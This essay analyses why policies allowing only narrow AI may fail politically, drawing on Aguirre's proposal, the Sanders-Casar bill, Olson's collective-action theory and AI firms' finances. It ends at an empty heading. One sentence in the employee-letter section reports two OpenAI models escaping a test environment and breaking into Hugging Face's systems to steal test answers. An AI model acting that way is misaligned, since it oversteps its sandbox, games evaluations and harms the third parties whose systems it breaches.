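# Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits in the politics of restricting general AI

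## The proposal to allow only narrow AI, and the argument about who pays

A narrow-only policy permits narrow AI and forbids or tightly limits highly capable general AI. Narrow AI does only one kind of task, even if it does it very well. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the structures of proteins at expert level or better but is useless for anything else. General AI can do most kinds of mental work. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude can write code, analyse an image and work through a physics problem without separate training for each. The dispute over narrow-only policy concerns general systems that reach or pass human level.

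Supporters of allowing only narrow AI worry that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They think this risk comes mostly from highly capable general systems, and that narrow tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. According to a standard argument in political science, their policy will fail whether or not they are right, because of who would lose and who would gain from it.

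### Aguirre's proposal

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), calls on governments to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to superintelligence. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human mental tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

Aguirre thinks the danger lies in AI systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight, as a financial trading bot does. It is strong in generality if it handles tasks nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He considers a system with only one of these properties fairly easy to manage.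 He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that did so could replace people wholesale. It could also design its own successors, and he thinks nobody could control the results.

His rules are stricter for systems that have more of the properties. They rely mainly on the safety case, a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a level the authorities have set.

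| System | To train it | To release it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one (AlphaFold, GPT-4) | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two (MuZero, a game-playing program) | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three (full AGI) | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
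| Any model above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps in the last row apply to compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into an AI system. Aguirre would start with a cap of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. When he wrote, leading models had taken roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations to train, so the cap allowed ten to a hundred times more training compute. He concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is still useful as a limit because an inspector can count it without having to decide whether a system is "general", which experts will keep disagreeing about.

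Enforcement would rely on controls built into the chips. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the great majority of the chips, and a handful of firms such as NVIDIA design them. Each chip could hold a secret cryptographic key and a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit cluster size. Large clusters would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", perhaps the chip seller or a regulator. Each permission would cover a fixed amount of computation, and the cluster would stop if the governor withheld the next one.

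Aguirre imagines the American government acting first by asking companies to halt any training run above the cap. Within about a year, it would require developers to register runs above 10^25 operations and chipmakers to build in the controls. A treaty with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips would follow, along with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the meantime, he would make developers of systems strong in all three properties strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. He expects most firms to respond by not building full AGI until they can show they control it.

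Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would weaken as algorithms became more efficient. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable general models became more efficient at that rate, a regulator would have to cut the cap tenfold about every two and a half years to hold capability constant.

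In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of his chapter on alternatives, Aguirre proposes keeping a good deal of AI. He would allow narrow systems, even superhuman ones, and passive "oracles" that answer questions but take no actions. He would also allow general systems at human level, and assemblies of smaller parts whose workings people can follow. He thinks biologists and physicists with such tools could achieve nearly everything that AGI promises, but cures for some diseases would arrive later, which he calls "a real cost".

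### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the nearest thing in an American legislature to a proposal to allow only narrow AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

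That wording is narrower than the sponsors' first proposal. Earlier in September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the planned bill by Sanders and Casar, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. That test would arguably have covered a general model about as good as a competent professional at many kinds of office work. The bill as introduced would ban a model only if it were better than people at most things.

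Below the level of the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which Stan reports as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, and about the level at which he would only ask developers to register. By the estimate he cites, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover work on models of that size and larger. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

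The bill would require firms to submit plans before development and win approval before public release, as Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Depending on how broadly regulators read "deceive humans", the ban could cover many general models already in use or almost none. The bill's practical effect therefore depends largely on regulators who have not yet been appointed.

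Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. In their earlier summary, Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and proposed a "corporate death penalty", in effect forced dissolution, for companies that broke the ban.

Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress whose members had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Sponsors sometimes introduce such bills to publicize a position. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

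### How far both stand from a strict narrow-only rule

A strict narrow-only rule would forbid every highly capable general system. Neither proposal does this.

Aguirre would leave human-level general AI on the market. Below the compute caps, he would license full AGI to a developer who could guarantee a bounded risk of major harm, which seems slightly inconsistent with his call to close the gates to it. His tiers prohibit outright only systems above the caps. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, another group's plan with categorical prohibitions and a single international body for all frontier development, but he thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

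The bill's pause would exempt models below 10^25 operations, and general systems short of superintelligence could return afterward under charter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the "medical breakthroughs" that the technology might bring.

Both schemes could also catch some narrow AI. The bill's pause depends on the number of operations used in training, regardless of how general the model is, so it would cover a protein model that took 10^25 operations to train, just as it would a chatbot. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive, because of what a user might do with it. Real proposals therefore base their restrictions on a mixture of compute, capability, danger and generality. As under a strict rule, though, the heaviest restrictions still fall on the companies that train the largest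 general models, and this is the similarity that matters for the political argument.

### The argument about who pays

The argument relies on a few terms from economics and political science. Collective action is people working together for a result they will share. A public good, such as clean air, is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. A concentrated cost is a loss that falls on a few parties, each with a large stake. A diffuse benefit is a gain spread across so many people that no one's own effort noticeably affects whether it arrives.

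A lower risk of catastrophe closely fits the definition of a public good. If a limit on general AI prevents a disaster, it protects a woman who campaigned for the limit for two years and her neighbour who never heard of it equally. Strictly speaking, neither had a selfish reason to help, since one person's effort would almost certainly make no difference to the outcome.

The argument then goes as follows.

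1. The costs of a limit on general AI fall on few parties with large stakes.
2. The benefit of a limit spreads over everyone alive and everyone not yet born.
3. Few parties with large stakes organise better than many people who share a benefit.
4. Laws follow organised pressure.

So opponents will block a limit, weaken it or secure its repeal.

Claims 1 and 2 are about AI, claim 3 is about groups in general, and claim 4 is about how governments behave. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reasons for claim 3 in 1965. The conclusion depends on all four. If claim 4 is false, AI companies could out-organise everybody else and still lose to legislators who fear the voters. If claim 1 is false because a limit would also take something valuable from hundreds of millions of ordinary users, the limit might have more opponents than the argument supposes, but these users would have as much trouble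 organising as the limit's supporters.

Aguirre gives some support to claim 1, though he is arguing for a limit. He counts it as an advantage of his scheme that "only a few major companies" would face requirements, since a regulator can easily watch a few companies. But concentrating the requirements this way also gives each of those companies a large and obvious motive to fight them. He writes that regulation with real force is sure to meet industry opposition, and he points to SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considers quite light and that most AI companies opposed in public or in private. He says his plan lacks political and social will. He thinks the will could come from intense work by education and advocacy groups or from a serious disaster caused by AI, and he hopes for the former.

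Because claim 2 includes future people, the imbalance is worse than in most disputes over regulation. People who breathe polluted air are badly organised, but they can vote, sue and turn up at a hearing, whereas people born in 2090 can do none of these things and their interests count only as much as living people choose.

Opponents can block a restriction, weaken it or repeal it, and the two proposals are vulnerable at different stages. The Sanders-Casar bill may well go no further than introduction. If it did pass, the contest would move to the new department, whose rules would end the pause. A company that helped to shape those rules could recover through its charter much of what it had lost under the statute. Aguirre's caps could gradually stop restraining anything, even without being repealed. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year, so the cap has to keep falling.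 Supporters would have to win that fight again every few years, while opponents would need only to prevent a change.

The word "will" in the conclusion is too strong. Claims 3 and 4 describe tendencies with exceptions, so the argument can establish at most that a limit is unlikely to pass and last. It has no bearing on whether a limit would be wise, because its steps concern how costs and benefits are distributed, not which are larger. Someone could accept every step whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million or one in two.

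## Why small groups with large stakes organise more easily

People who share an interest often do nothing about it, even when they agree on what they want and how to get it. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that this can happen even if they are neither lazy nor ill-informed, because a self-interested person in a large group will free-ride even on a benefit she badly wants. Claim 3, that a few parties with large stakes organise better than many with a shared benefit, rests on this reasoning.

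Olson started from competitive markets. Wheat farmers would all like a higher price and could raise it by all growing less, but a single farmer who cut his output would lose sales without moving the price. He has a similar reason not to pay for a lobby that seeks price supports, since his contribution won't affect whether it succeeds. Loyalty doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Olson pointed out that, despite patriotism, no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

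### The decision rule

Suppose a town's property owners could win a tax rebate by lobbying. Call the rebate's value to all of them together *V*, the cost of the lobbying *C*, and the fraction of the value that goes to one particular owner *F*. If she paid the whole bill herself, she would receive *F* × *V* and spend *C*. So she has reason to act alone whenever

*F* > *C* / *V*

Someone who owns a tenth of the town's property would pay for the lobbying if it cost less than a tenth of what the owners together stood to save, but someone who owns a ten-thousandth would pay only if it cost less than a ten-thousandth of that amount.

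Olson also worked out how much a member would spend on the group's common interest. She stops when her next dollar brings her only a dollar of benefit. If she receives a fifth of the group's gain, that dollar still brings the group five, so the group would do better if she spent more. Even small groups therefore tend to spend too little on their common interests. Once the member with the most at stake has spent as much as she wants to, the others have little reason to add more, so she usually carries more than her share of the cost. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

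### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the rule. An imaginary law would cost each of five firms $100 billion and be worth $4,000 to each of 250 million adults. Spending $10 million for or against the law shifts its chance of passing by one percentage point, and smaller sums shift it in proportion. The expected gain from a contribution is the contributor's stake multiplied by the change in that chance.

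| | One firm | One citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Loses $100 billion if the law passes | Gains $4,000 if the law passes |
| Total stake of everyone on that side | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| Contribution | $10 million | $50 |
| Effect on the law's chance | 1 percentage point | 0.000005 percentage points |
| Expected gain to the contributor | $1 billion | $0.0002 |
| Expected gain to everyone on that side | $5 billion | $50,000 |

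The law's gains would be twice its losses, but the firm can expect to get back a hundred times what it spends, and the citizen only a fiftieth of a cent.

Her stake is eighty times the $50 she would give, and she would give it at once if it settled the matter. She holds back because it would change almost nothing. Even if the law were worth $10 million to her, her $50 would bring an expected gain of only 50 cents. To break even, she would need a stake of $1 billion.

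If every adult gave $50, they would raise $12.5 billion, or 1,250 times the cost of the firm's campaign. Each would happily accept that arrangement, but would do slightly better if everyone else gave and she did not.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether one member would act alone and, if not, whether anyone would notice a member holding back.

In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough to justify paying the full cost alone. Such a group will probably get what it wants, and it may not need an organisation. The five firms are a privileged group, since any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. A group of 400 equal firms sharing the same $500 billion loss would also be privileged. With more than 500 firms, no single firm's expected gain would cover the $10 million.

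In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay for the shared benefit alone, but the group is small enough that the others notice the loss when one stops paying. A firm in a trade association of thirty might keep paying its dues because it fears the rest would quit if it stopped, or it might stop and gamble that they would continue. Olson thought theory could not settle which would happen.

A *latent* group, such as the 250 million citizens, is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member. Olson's test is whether others notice, which depends heavily on the number of members but also on how unequal their stakes are. Large groups also cost more to organise, because somebody has to find the members, bargain over who pays what and hire staff before the group obtains anything.

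The lobbying of Olson's time mostly fitted this pattern. An index of organisations that filed American lobbying reports in the late 1940s had 1,247 entries, of which 825 represented business. Most trade associations were small, and in metal products 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. But Olson warned against concluding that business as a whole is powerful. An industry with a dozen firms can organise to win a tariff, while the whole business community is a large group and organises poorly on broad national questions. By the same reasoning, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, could easily organise among themselves and still fail to get the rest of business to join them.

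### How some large groups organise anyway

Labour unions, farmers and doctors all had strong lobbies in 1965, although each group had far too many members for anyone to notice a single contribution. Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are private rewards for those who contribute or penalties for those who don't. The shared benefit can't serve as a selective incentive, because by definition it also goes to people who gave nothing.

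An organisation that only lobbies will rarely have selective incentives to offer, because it can't lawfully force people to join and has nothing to sell them. Olson therefore argued that the big economic lobbies were by-products of organisations that people had joined for other reasons. Unions could make membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations drew members through cooperatives and insurance companies. The American Medical Association gave doctors reasons to stay even if they didn't care about its politics. It helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 per cent of doctors in one Michigan survey received.

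A new organisation formed to build support for a limit on general AI would have to pay all the costs of organising and would have few private benefits to offer its members. A union or professional body that took up the cause would already have paid most of those costs.

Olson thought his theory gave little insight into philanthropic and religious lobbies, or into people who work for causes they know to be lost. In a footnote on utopian movements, he added that if someone believes a benefit is infinite, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, could justify her contribution. A belief that strong could turn a large group into a privileged one. Campaigners against human extinction may well think this way, although in the invented example a person acting only for herself would need a stake worth $1 billion to her.

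### Whether size is really a handicap

The arithmetic is very different if the citizen cares about other people. Her $50 contribution has an expected value of only $0.0002 to her, but $50,000 to citizens as a whole. If she values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of her own, she breaks even. Olson argued that even a person who ignored her own interests would not contribute to a large group, because nobody could perceive the difference she made. That argument seems weak, because a tiny change in the odds on a trillion dollars has a large expected value whether or not anyone perceives it. It works only for people who disregard effects too small to notice, though there are probably many of them.

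Rich donors can escape the problem more easily because they can see what their money does. A philanthropist who paid for the whole $10 million campaign could expect to gain $40 personally. She would need some other motive, but she would not have to recruit 200,000 people to give $50 each. Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) found that money of this kind was common. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations concerned with public policy, excluding unions and individual companies, and received 564 usable replies. About a fifth were citizen groups, open to anyone regardless of occupation. Walker concluded that the founding and survival of groups depended even more on raising money from outside the membership than on how leaders attracted members, the subject of most earlier research. Foundations, governments, wealthy individuals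 and other patrons paid for many of the citizen groups that Olson's theory would not predict.

Walker could survey only groups that existed, so his results leave out causes that never found a patron and can't show how often diffuse interests go unorganised. They do show that a diffuse interest can get a professional lobby without millions of people first agreeing to pay for one.

A large group is also more likely to include such a patron. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that the effect of group size depends on "jointness of supply", meaning how far the cost of a benefit stays the same as more people share it. Lighting a harbour, for example, costs no more for a thousand ships than for ten. When extra beneficiaries don't add to the cost, a larger group is likely to include a few people wealthy or committed enough to provide the benefit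 for everyone. Reducing the risk of catastrophe is an extreme case, since protecting eight billion people from extinction costs no more than protecting half of them.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, built a model in which larger groups can be more likely to win. Groups compete over a decision, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Individuals free-ride on their own side, as Olson supposed. But Olson's argument works best if each further unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, and Esteban and Ray assume that each is more burdensome. A person's first hour of campaigning in a week is little trouble, while the fortieth may put her job at risk. A large group can then produce a given amount of effort with less total burden, because it draws on many people's easy first hours. Each member does less than she would in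 a small group, but the total can be greater.

How fast the cost of effort must rise for the larger group to have the better chance depends on the prize. Esteban and Ray measure this rise as the percentage increase in the cost of one more unit of effort when effort goes up by one per cent. If that figure is at least 1, as it is when total cost grows with the square of effort, the larger group has the better chance even if its members must divide a fixed sum. If the prize is a public good, which extra members don't dilute, any figure above zero is enough.

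In the example of the invented law, the citizens' chance of winning depends heavily on how quickly the cost of effort rises. Extending the equations to unequal stakes gives the citizens about a 59 per cent chance if everyone's costs grow with the square of effort, but only about one in 25 million if each unit of effort costs the same as the last.

Neither figure is a forecast. The first assumes that a giant firm and a citizen who have spent the same amount would find it equally painful to spend another dollar. It also relies on every citizen doing about a 35-millionth of what a firm does, which she is willing to do because the first moment of effort in the model is no burden. This describes voting or signing a petition fairly well, and Olson thought that many people treat the burden of voting as too small to notice. It describes building an organisation much less well. Esteban and Ray also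 expect their condition to fit better where people contribute time than where wealthy groups contribute money. Their model therefore gives a reason to expect more from volunteers than Olson did, but hardly any reason to expect less from AI companies.

The direct evidence on group size is mixed. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small groups did, although each person's contribution had almost no effect. In the 21 Himalayan villages examined in *Group Size and Collective Action*, medium-sized villages guarded their shared forests much better than small or large ones. Both findings count against a simple rule that smaller is better, but they are less informative about a group of 250 million strangers, the kind at issue here.

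Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) disputes the more basic claim that organisation is the main obstacle for diffuse interests such as those of consumers. In his view, their hard task is to convince legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's. They succeed through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and parts of industry unite around a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm. Trumbull uses this idea to explain why industry had less power over European farm policy and US drug policy than people commonly think.

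If Trumbull is right, the citizen's failure to give $50 may not matter much. Supporters of a limit on AI can appeal to protection from harm, but their opponents can appeal to access to useful products, which Trumbull also counts as a way to win legitimacy. The coalitions he describes include some firms, so a diffuse interest may still need an organised ally.

### Whether laws follow organised pressure

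Olson mainly explained who organises. Claim 4, that laws follow organised pressure, goes a step further. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman took that step in their theories of regulation, although Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, objected that Peltzman's theory could not explain why governments later deregulated the same industries.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, reads Olson as advising people who want to predict political outcomes to look less at opinion polls and more at the weight of the interest groups on each side. Politicians want votes, he argues, and can safely ignore a voter who is unaware of an issue or won't change her vote over it. He also thinks wealth turns into political power only imperfectly, because an industry's power also depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, where those votes are,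 and how sympathetic the public is. AI companies and their investors have the money, and put a good deal of it into the 2026 American elections, but their strength on the other factors is less obvious.

Olson was more cautious about claim 4 than some of his readers. In an appendix added in 1971, he discussed the economist Richard Wagner's objection that politicians may propose laws that help an unorganised group simply to win its votes. A politician who does this is a policy entrepreneur, someone who mobilises an unorganised public behind a measure. Olson called Wagner's point "certainly correct" and maintained only that being organised still matters a good deal.

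The best-known attempt to measure organised groups' influence on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which of some forty powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

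When Gilens and Page accounted for affluent Americans and interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans barely predicted policy, although they appeared to when considered alone. Interest groups still had a substantial effect. The estimated chance of a policy change being adopted was about 16 per cent when groups were strongly aligned against it and 47 per cent when they were strongly aligned in favour. Business groups had nearly twice as much effect as groups with a mass membership.

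Critics have mostly attacked the finding about ordinary citizens. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views the government is following. Omar Bashir ran simulations in 2015 and found that the statistical model could badly underestimate middle-income Americans' influence. He also stressed that the model accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

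These criticisms weaken the popular summary of the study, that America is an oligarchy, more than its result about interest groups. That result still gives claim 4 some support, although it may partly reflect groups taking up causes that already looked likely to win. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on. This gave them 98 issues, many of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 people on the various sides and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002.

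The side that spent more on lobbying or campaign contributions won only about half the time. One reason is that lobbying sides are coalitions. A rich company often has poor allies and rich opponents, so resources tend to be more evenly matched between sides than between individual groups. Another is that wealthy groups' past victories are already part of the law, so a study of attempts to change the law won't count them. The sample also leaves out issues on which nobody lobbied, where Olson would expect to find the worst-organised people.

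The strongest pattern was the advantage of the status quo. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about six issues in ten. Legislators have little time, and a proposal can fail at many points, so its opponents need only raise enough doubt at one of them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gilens and Page counted the powerful groups on each side, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared how much the sides spent. A broad line-up of groups could easily matter even if an extra $10 million usually doesn't. If so, the firm in the invented example is probably overestimating what its campaign will achieve. It would have more reason for confidence if no wealthy group opposed it, because the usual balance between coalitions would then be missing.

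General AI is legal now, so in a fight over a narrow-only policy the status quo would at first favour the frontier labs. If a limit passed, the status quo would favour its supporters, and the labs would have to get a repeal past the same obstacles those supporters had faced. This would help a fixed ban most, and would help a compute cap like Aguirre's much less because the cap has to keep falling.

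## What AI firms and investors would lose

The claim that a limit's costs fall on a few parties with large stakes is easiest to defend for the frontier labs. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings give an unusually clear picture of what one lab could lose. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The share sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

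Both companies earn their money mainly by selling access to general models, so a strict narrow-only rule would end most of their current revenue. Aguirre's cap would cost them less, because they could keep selling their existing models and would mostly lose the growth they expected from much larger ones.

### Money already committed and profits hoped for

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. Investors therefore paid roughly 22 times annual revenue for a company that had just made a quarterly operating loss of $567 million. They were paying for expected future profits, and such expectations can change fast. Some people had suggested a value of $2 trillion only weeks before the company set a price range that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

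If a limit destroyed those expected profits, early investors would mostly lose gains on paper. The people who bought shares in November would lose cash, because they had just paid $81 billion for a share of the same profits. As more shares change hands, more of the owners will have paid a high price, so more of the losses from a limit would be savings rather than paper gains.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mainly on computing, and has spent very little of it so far. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly less than the share sale raised. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts about half of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance.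 But Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computing, with some exceptions.

A narrow-only rule would forbid certain models but not renting computers, so it might not release Anthropic from these contracts. Without its main product the company could hardly pay, and much of the loss would pass to Google and Amazon. Adding up the industry's figures would greatly overstate the total stake, because Anthropic's commitment to Google is also Google's expected revenue, part of which goes on to Google's own suppliers.

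### Chip makers, cloud companies and lenders

Nvidia, a supplier, makes the largest profits in AI today. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's valuation, that is money already earned. Nvidia has also bet heavily on future demand, with supply commitments that had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Some of its chips run narrow tools, so even a strict rule would not eliminate all of its data-centre sales.

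Cloud companies depend on AI labs as customers. OpenAI reportedly spent $34 billion in 2025, close to half of it with Microsoft, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That contract could bring SpaceX up to $45 billion by May 2029, but inter.capital notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX would therefore bear most of the loss if a limit on AI made the computing useless to Anthropic.

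Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A company set up for the purpose would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would earn only interest however well Anthropic did, but could lose their capital if it stopped paying. The chip designer Broadcom would bear some of that loss, because it was to support the chips' resale value for the safer part of the debt.

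### Asset revaluation

Two companies that lose the same sum may not fight equally hard, because one of them may have something else to sell. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) built a theory around this difference in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They argued that scholars of climate politics had paid too much attention to free-riding among countries and too little to distributive conflict, the struggle within a country between a policy's winners and losers. In their example, Saudi Arabia not only lets other countries pay for cutting emissions but also tries to stop them from cutting at all, because the cuts would reduce the value of its oil.

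Their theory divides asset owners into two main groups. One owns assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and the other owns assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. A strict climate policy lowers the value of oil fields and protects the value of coastal property. Valuable assets also give their owners political power, because owners can pay for lobbying and governments hesitate to damage an important industry even if it doesn't lobby. By changing what assets are worth, each policy therefore also changes who has the power to shape the next one.

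Colgan, Green and Hale call a conflict "existential" when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. An oil company facing a slightly higher tax can bargain over the rate, but it has much less to bargain about if it faces closure. Its behaviour also depends on how easily it can put its wealth to another use. One owner may avoid the loss by selling the asset, but the buyer then has the same reason to fight the policy.

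The theory implies that delay makes a limit on AI harder to pass. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in late May 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November, which gave its owners more to lose and more money to resist with. Campaigners who spend several years building support may find that the opposition has grown faster. But if a limit passed and lasted, the industry would shrink, and so would its power to repeal the limit.

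Climate change harms some owners long before others, and those harmed early can organise in response. In 2018, for example, California crab fishermen sued thirty fossil fuel companies. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not first ruin one well-organised industry, so the danger itself may create few business allies for a limit on general AI. Ordinary competition from general AI could create more allies.

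| Asset | Effect of a strict narrow-only rule | Owner's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Lose nearly all their value | Fights for survival |
| Chips and data centres | Keep some value if narrow tools can use them | Opposes, but can partly adapt |
| Specialist products that run on general models | Stop working until the owner finds a replacement | Opposes |
| Narrow tools with their own models | Face less competition | May support |
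| Products that general AI could replace | Keep their customers for longer | May support, unless the owner also relies on general AI |

A data centre that serves a chatbot could train protein models instead, but only if there were enough demand to fill it. A strict rule would put a lot of surplus computing capacity on the market at once, and rents would probably fall. That would hurt data centre owners but help companies that make narrow AI tools. A long notice period would reduce the owners' losses because chips go out of date within several years anyway, though buildings and power connections last much longer.

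Restricting general AI would help some specialist AI companies and hurt others. A company with its own model for finding drug molecules would lose a possible competitor, while a company whose legal research tool runs on Claude would lose the model its product depends on. Even companies that own narrow models would have to trust regulators to keep exempting them.

Software companies, translation agencies and call-centre operators might all welcome a limit on general AI that protected them from competition. But many of them could put general models into their own products, and would then want the models to stay legal. Their gain from a limit is also less certain than a lab's loss, since they might keep their customers for only a few more years. Business support for a strict rule would therefore probably be weaker than business opposition.

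The largest companies own both narrow tools and general models. Google makes AlphaFold and its own general models, and it sells computing to Anthropic. Colgan, Green and Hale place such mixed owners between the two extremes and expect them to change position when the balance of their assets changes. Google might tolerate a limit on general AI if narrow tools earned it more than general ones, but the size of its contract with Anthropic suggests this is a long way off.

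### The employee letter

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. There were 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

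The letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. But the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted the companies to have the option later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

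Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A lab that slows alone loses customers and a lab that races alone gains them, so each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both race. A government could change this by holding both to the same rule.

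A shared slowdown would also protect the labs' own businesses. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting incidents or government intervention could hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In this respect a lab is like an oil rig in a hurricane zone, which Colgan, Green and Hale cite as an asset that both contributes to climate change and is vulnerable to it.

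The employees' request is therefore compatible with their employers' interests. It is poor evidence that either would accept a narrow-only rule, because a slowdown would leave existing models on sale, while a strict rule would take them off the market. The letter shows that many people inside the labs think the race between them is dangerous. Some may be willing to give up money to reduce that danger, but the letter doesn't establish this, because preparing for a possible slowdown would cost them very little.

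### Where the industry divides

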